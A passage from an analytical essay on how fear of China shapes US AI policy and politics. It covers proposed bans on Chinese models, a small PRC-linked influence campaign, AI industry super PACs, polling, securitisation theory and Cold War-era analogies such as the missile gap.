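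*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, quotes a better reason that Mast gave in June 2026. He said that if America gets, six days before China, a model that can find security flaws, it has six days to repair them, whereas China could use a six-day lead to exploit them. This is the argument about first access to a dangerous model, applied to a very short lead. Six days would not be enough to repair much, but the claim is specific enough for an engineer to check, unlike the comparison with Spider-Man.

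### The proposal to ban Chinese models

The House chairmen's November 2026 report is about Chinese AI models, which many American companies already use. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare review, reports that in August 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

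The investigators looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, would take six months.

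The House Select Committee on China gave its announcement a dramatic title, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). But Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

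The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner reply that the drawbacks will come later. They cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

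This is decent evidence that some people in Beijing want foreigners to depend on Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that they could suddenly exploit that dependence. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for the next one. Missing later improvements would hurt, but the company would have time to switch. A supplier who gives away a machine and hopes to sell the next one might be a better comparison than Huawei's network equipment.

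Uren finds the report's discussion of security "a bit handwavy". The chairmen say the risks are growing but that ordinary tests might not detect them. Uren points out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted and puts several layers of checks around the models. Uren sees a more serious danger in American labs losing customers to Chinese models that are good enough and much cheaper. However, some of the chairmen's evidence is in a classified annex, so the security case may be stronger than outsiders can tell.

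The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they include banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping local governments and others from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The government had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. The chairmen also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren favours this. It would be useful even to people who think the threat is exaggerated, because companies would have more models to choose from.

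Before Congress acted, the investigation had already prompted Cursor to tell the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint reports. That could mean what Beijing might do with the models or what Washington might do to companies that use them. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, also makes the Grok models, so it has a commercial reason to replace a Chinese model with its own.

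### Against critics at home

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill about the threat AI might pose to human existence, and called for more international cooperation. Two speakers were Chinese: Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The following week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

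In March, Sanders had also introduced a bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of AI data centres. Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, said that China was using propaganda in a coordinated effort to turn Americans against data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". He wrote that Beijing "cannot out-build us, so it is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". As evidence, he cited an article about Chinese state media's coverage of rising energy costs linked to American data centres. Kelly's group receives funding from Meta, one of the companies building these data centres.

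The specialists Capelouto (2026) interviewed for *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* thought it far-fetched that China was doing much to drive opposition to US data centers. Samm Sacks said Americans had started the argument themselves and Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave."

Better evidence of Chinese interference appeared two months later, when OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The first probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They then posted these on X under the names of invented Americans, often next to links to real news stories. The second group made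 cartoons attacking Trump's tariffs and America's pursuit of technological dominance, and told ChatGPT to leave Xi Jinping out of them.

There was a covert Chinese campaign against American data centres, but it achieved almost nothing. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale for how far influence operations spread. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that the operators were trying to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

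OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if Americans thought Beijing was behind the opposition to them, so its admission that the campaign failed is more believable. But the company could see only the operators who used ChatGPT. It notes that Chinese influence operations also rely on Chinese models, which they can run on their own computers, so it may have missed other campaigns.

Rosen (2026) soon used the report to attack Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. In *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rosen begins by calling China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the dispute over data centres. Rosen accuses the two politicians of unwittingly helping Beijing, and says the Chinese campaign makes Sanders's conduct look even more reprehensible. Near the end, Rosen concedes that the campaign seems to have had little effect.

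Nothing in OpenAI's report connects Sanders to the operation. The panel was a public event where named speakers discussed human extinction, while the fake accounts complained about electricity bills. A claim can also be true even if a foreign government wants people to believe it. Whether a data centre raises a town's electricity prices depends on the local grid and on who pays for the new equipment, not on a few dozen fake accounts on X.

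### Advertisements, influencers and the midterms

Companies and investors have also paid to take the message directly to voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements saying that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to protect its competitive edge.

That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reports that it began with $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A sister organisation, Build American AI, launched in the autumn to campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains that it is a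 non-profit and does not have to name its donors.

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a 2026 WIRED report that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. In the campaign's first phase, influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines or getting more done. In the second, marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars a video to warn that Chinese AI endangered Americans' jobs, personal data and security. The suggested scripts had them talk about staying ahead of China as they cooked or looked after their children. Some refused because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

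Some of the posts were labeled as advertisements, but they did not always make clear who had paid for them, so a viewer might not know that the sponsors had investments in American AI. This doesn't make the warnings false. Nobody has published evidence on whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

In the midterm elections, Leading the Future faced a rival, Public First, which wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

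| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future has the better record, but it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. In those races it was probably buying goodwill. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the groups' spending for The Intercept shortly before the election. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the analysis found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. It also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies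 in Delaware, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

The most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost it in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

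Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts the spending, by a closely linked group, at $4.8 million. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, presumably counting only races where the groups spent money in the autumn.

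It is hard to tell how much any of this had to do with China. The elections went badly for Republicans generally, and Democrats in Texas and Ohio won after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Dan Cassino, who runs a polling institute at Fairleigh Dickinson University, had told Roll Call that talk of a race might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he doubted that voters would accept higher energy prices for national security, since they were already refusing to over the war with Iran. By the election, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres.

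Candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always take its side. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the network's spending, wants federal guardrails.

But the network may not need many reliable allies. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore stop a bill by persuading 41 senators, and senators in both parties already accept the argument that the United States risks losing to China.

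## Why the alarm persuades

The alarm about losing to China seems to persuade officials more than the public, and some of the likely reasons are much older than AI. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters ask them to choose between speed and safety, they choose safety by wide margins, even when the question mentions China. Polls therefore only partly support the idea that senators accept the argument because their voters do.

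### What voters say

In June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 per cent thought it somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports similar answers from 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more, and the same share gave that rating to how concerned they would be if China became the leader. But neither survey asked what people would give up for American leadership, so the answers show little more than that they would prefer the United States to lead.

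Many Americans also believe that China is already ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced and only 12 per cent said the United States was, although tests of released models have consistently put American ones months ahead. This belief is older than DeepSeek. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, asked 2,000 adults to each rate the AI research of one of the two countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 52 per cent rated China's above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 per cent for America's.

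Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell Pew Research Center that China was more advanced (43 per cent against 30), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 against 54). Women differed from men in the same way. If fear of being behind were the main reason people wanted to race, we would expect the opposite pattern.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in AI but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership in it. It concluded that the worry comes from how people feel about China in general. That seems plausible, and it would explain why news about benchmarks does so little to calm people.

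The answers are very different when a poll offers a choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a later Fox News question that did not mention China. *The AI Safety Majority* (Gallup and AI Policy Institute, 2026) offered similar choices. The table paraphrases the questions.

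| Poll | The choice | Caution | Speed or no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Gallup | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation that puts protecting the public first, or promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
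| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. He would have had little reason to want this result, since he chaired the commission that warned in 2021 that America was unprepared.

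Voters gave the same answer when the choice was harsher. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if those rules might hand China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though their support was weaker than Democrats'. In an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Voters apparently want both safety and the lead, but put safety first if they can't have both.

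Groups with a stake in the debate tend to publish the poll findings that suit them. The industry association TechNet's *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) emphasises that 70 per cent of voters were concerned that China could beat the United States, and that 67 per cent thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to keep up. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll for a coalition of actors, musicians and writers, whose work AI threatens. Both results can be true, because voters can worry about China and still refuse to give up their state's laws, as the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (2025) found.

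Still, voters give up nothing by telling a pollster they would accept second place, just as they give up nothing by saying they want to come first. Nobody told these voters what losing the lead would involve, and their answers might change after a serious Chinese cyberattack.

### Testing the message itself

To find out whether talk of China changes minds, researchers need to give some people the message, withhold it from others and compare their answers.

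The conservative polling group America's New Majority Project asked people whether they preferred to limit rapid AI development or allow it, raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while support for limits fell from 66 to 50, cutting the lead for limits from 47 points to 17. But everyone heard the message, so there was no comparison group, and people who are asked the same question twice with an argument in between can usually guess which way the pollster expects them to move.

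Zhang and Dafoe ran a proper experiment. All their respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The rest read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
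- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement that America should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race, and that it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead of China made little difference to either answer. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI.

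This doesn't show that the China message is useless, because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race with China. The experiment measured only the added effect of a call to win that race. Hawking's article contained the same warning as Musk's but had no clear effect, so the messenger or the wording may have mattered more than the argument. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

More recent experiments have not measured how much today's warnings about China change public opinion, including the warnings that companies pay influencers to deliver. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, but not what the candidate said about China. It also showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks about cutting red tape to help American companies win. More voters agreed with it (35 per cent)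 than disagreed (21 per cent), but 60 per cent agreed with a quotation from Pope Leo about building AI with moral care. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* did use a Chinese breakthrough as its scenario, but with 42 volunteers from one online group, far too few to measure a modest effect.

### Turning a technology into an emergency

In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how such warnings work on governments. They used the word *securitisation* for the process that turns an ordinary political question into a matter of survival. A speaker says that something precious, usually the nation, faces an existential threat that justifies measures people would not normally accept. If the audience agrees, the usual rules and arguments lose much of their force.

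In an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A reader who accepts this can no longer weigh a safety rule's benefits against its drawbacks, because any delay might help bring about the worst outcome. Yet people can hold this belief and still want safety rules. Abiri points out that President Biden used his farewell address to warn about the dangers of AI, but also insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in it.

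*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications and many policy documents that use the phrase "AI cold war", which it traces to a WIRED article of October 2018. The paper argues that a "race" or "competition" need not involve the military, whereas "cold war" and "arms race" present the other country as an enemy. American politicians often use these terms interchangeably, so a listener can agree that companies are competing and then hear that competition described as a war.

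In the theory, a warning succeeds only if its audience accepts the exceptional measure. Congress and recent presidents accepted the controls on chips and rented computing power, but the Senate refused to suspend the states' AI laws. The alarm has been much more effective at justifying measures that restrict China and its suppliers than measures that take protection away from Americans.

The theory cannot show whether the threat is real, because a true warning about an enemy has the same form as a false one. He and Heeks give reasonable grounds for treating AI as a security matter, including that the same systems have civilian and military uses and that software is harder to contain than missiles. They also cite critics who think the danger from China is exaggerated, but some of the critics' evidence is now outdated. One count found 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, and an index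 ranked China 23rd in the world for its government's readiness to use AI. Within two years, Chinese models were only months behind American ones.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, apply securitisation theory to official documents from the European Union, the United States and China. Their collection covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the EU's AI Act, Biden's order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. It then scored each pair *x* and *y* with the formula

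score = ln[P(*x* and *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] / −ln P(*x* and *y*),

where P is the share of windows that contain the term or terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart.

The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European documents (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, America treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as a possible source of disorder.

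The American result is very fragile because it seems to depend on a single use of the word "robustness". The word appears in 15 windows, and a word used only once falls into exactly 15 sliding windows. By the same reasoning, the Chinese documents used "stability" about nine times and the European ones used "health" about 65 times, so the European result is the most solid.

Guo and Zhang also argue that governments which define AI so differently cannot really be competing over a single asset. That doesn't follow, because Washington and Beijing can disagree about the meaning of safety and still want the same chips. And since the study examines how each government describes AI rather than its rivals, it can't show whether fear of China made exceptional measures possible.

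### Why it is safer to warn

Even honest officials have a good reason to overstate a threat. If they miss a real one, people may die and everybody will know whom to blame, but most people forget warnings that don't come true.

Suppose an official thinks a threat is real with probability *q*. Missing a real threat would cost the official *M*, and warning of a false one would cost *F*. It is worth giving the warning if

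*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, which simplifies to *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a threat is nine times as harmful as giving a false warning, an official should warn whenever the probability of a threat is above 10 per cent. About nine in ten of the warnings given at just over that level will be false, even though it was reasonable to give each one.

The balance of harms may be different for the country. After a false warning, it pays for the unnecessary weapons or goes without the safety rules, while the official loses almost nothing. If a missed threat is only three times as harmful to the country as a false warning, the country should want to hear about threats that are more than 25 per cent likely to be real. Between 10 and 25 per cent, the official benefits from a warning that the country would be better off without. This is one way *threat inflation* can arise without anyone lying.

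For a company that sells weapons or wants permits for data centres, a false warning may even be profitable. *F* is then negative, and the company gains by warning however unlikely the threat is. It may well be right about China, but its warning is almost no evidence that the threat is real.

History broadly supports this account. Within two weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy and the Army removed their commanders in Hawaii. Presidents and senators still sought Sam Altman's advice after he made an unconfirmed claim about a Chinese AGI project. But people who overstate a threat sometimes suffer for it. The officials who said that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003 badly damaged their reputations, because an expensive war followed and inspectors then searched the country.

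It is hard to imagine an equally clear test of the alarm over AI. If China never builds AGI first, people who wanted America to race can say that racing worked. Samm Sacks told Capelouto that if Washington calls everything from robots to port cranes a Chinese security threat, the phrase stops meaning anything. That would hurt everyone, because an official with a well-founded warning about a Chinese hacking model would find it harder to get attention.

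### Six reasons to feel behind

Anyone can download and test many of China's best models, which ought to correct an exaggerated view of the threat. Qian tries to explain why the tests have not settled the matter. People in Washington often accept that Chinese models are months behind, but then say "but China" and name something else China is good at. Qian lists six of these advantages: three that go into making AI (talent, electricity and data) and three that come after it is built (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

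The argument about talent relies on a few famous researchers who left America for China, such as Tencent's Yao Shunyu. Qian cites research showing that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of America's top AI researchers that year. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. This is convincing evidence against a mass return, but it leaves out people who trained in China and never left. DeepSeek's success suggests that there are plenty of good ones.

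China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China generates less per person. The comparison per person is not very relevant, since a data centre needs a power station nearby, whatever the country's population. Qian argues more persuasively that electricity is of little use for AI without chips, though China's power stations would matter much more if Huawei learned to make enough of them.

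Chinese and American labs pretrain their models on much the same material, though people also expect China's surveillance system and huge population to give its labs better data. The material is similar because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, and companies such as WeChat keep their users' posts away from competitors. Post-training needs specialised examples, some of which Chinese labs still buy. Post-training also accounts for a growing share of the work. Qian quotes an estimate that it took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026.

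The other three advantages involve what happens after a lab has built a model. People usually argue that America is ahead only at the frontier and China is better at everything else, so America must keep its one advantage. China does lead in open-weight models, and many American companies use them. Its lead in spreading AI through the economy is much more doubtful, given Jeffrey Ding's evidence that China has been slow to adopt earlier technologies. In either case, a popular, cheap model does not bring a Chinese lab closer to building a more capable one.

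Qian thinks people who are anxious about losing pick out evidence that confirms their fear, treating a Chinese plan as an achievement or a famous researcher's return as a trend. This plausibly describes many conversations, but it is hard to test, and an anxious person may still be right. Some people who point to China's electricity have presumably thought carefully about what would happen if the chip shortage ended.

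Qian's more important point is about the size of America's lead. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter chip controls would put America further ahead and make it more comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei says the lead should be "as large as possible".

Wanting a large lead is sensible if getting it has no drawbacks. But if one way to get it is to build better models faster, a country could go on racing forever to gain enough of a lead to slow down. Anthropic does name a target, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but it has not promised to slow down by any particular amount once America gets there. Such a promise would be a good way to answer Qian. Without one, any lead can seem too short, because somebody can always find another Chinese advantage.

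### The missile gap

American politicians have made this sort of mistake before. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a committee of experts told President Eisenhower that by 1959 American bombers might be almost defenceless against Soviet missiles. Over the next four years, American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have.

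| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1960 estimate was therefore at least 35 times too high. Analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and assumed they would build that many. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But his first intercontinental missile was so large and awkward that he preferred to wait for a better one.

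Interests also played a part. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which would operate most American missiles, thought the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought it had only a few.

Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in 1958 and used it against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he would not publish the evidence. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could have made the difference, and nobody can say whether this one did. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap. The new administration expanded the missile programme anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

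He and Heeks quote a critic who uses this episode as a warning about AI. The comparison works best for things that outsiders can't see. Estimates of the gap between released American and Chinese models differ by a factor of two or three, not 35, because anyone can run the tests. A claim that China is secretly building AGI, or will do so because it could, is much more like the estimates of 1958, since outsiders can't check it.

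### Japan's thinking computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build what it called Fifth Generation computers. They would use many processors at once to reason with large stores of knowledge, and would understand speech and pictures. The following year the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take over the computer industry unless America responded.

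As part of America's response, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 to develop a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA's leaders had wanted a large computing programme anyway, and the Japanese project helped them persuade Congress to support it. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years. American computer companies also set up a joint research centre in Texas, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research. Amodei now wants Congress to do something similar for agreements to slow AI development.

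Japan had spent more than $400 million by 1992, when its government offered the project's software for free, but few people wanted it. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the specialised machines had lost their advantage. The American programme did not produce thinking machines either, though it paid for useful research on chips and parallel computing.

Americans had treated a published ambition as a forecast, the same mistake Qian sees in how they read Chinese plans. But this false alarm was much less harmful than the missile gap, since it mostly led to spending on research. Whether an exaggerated threat does damage depends a good deal on what people use it to justify.

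Americans who worried about Japanese technology in general also had reason to worry. In the same years, Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful memory chip, stopped making them in 1985, and by about 1986 Japanese companies were selling more chips of all kinds than American ones. Someone who dismissed every warning about Japan because the Fifth Generation project looked overambitious would have missed Japan's gains in chips.

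### A threat that arrived early

Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one. On 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953. By then the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb, on 29 August, and American aircraft had collected the fallout.

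The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after America did. Stalin had given the project enormous resources, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on enough information about the American plutonium bomb for Soviet scientists to copy its design. Analysts who estimated how long the Soviet Union would take by itself left out this help. Anyone who estimates how soon China could match an American model has to allow for similar help, since Chinese labs learn from American models too.
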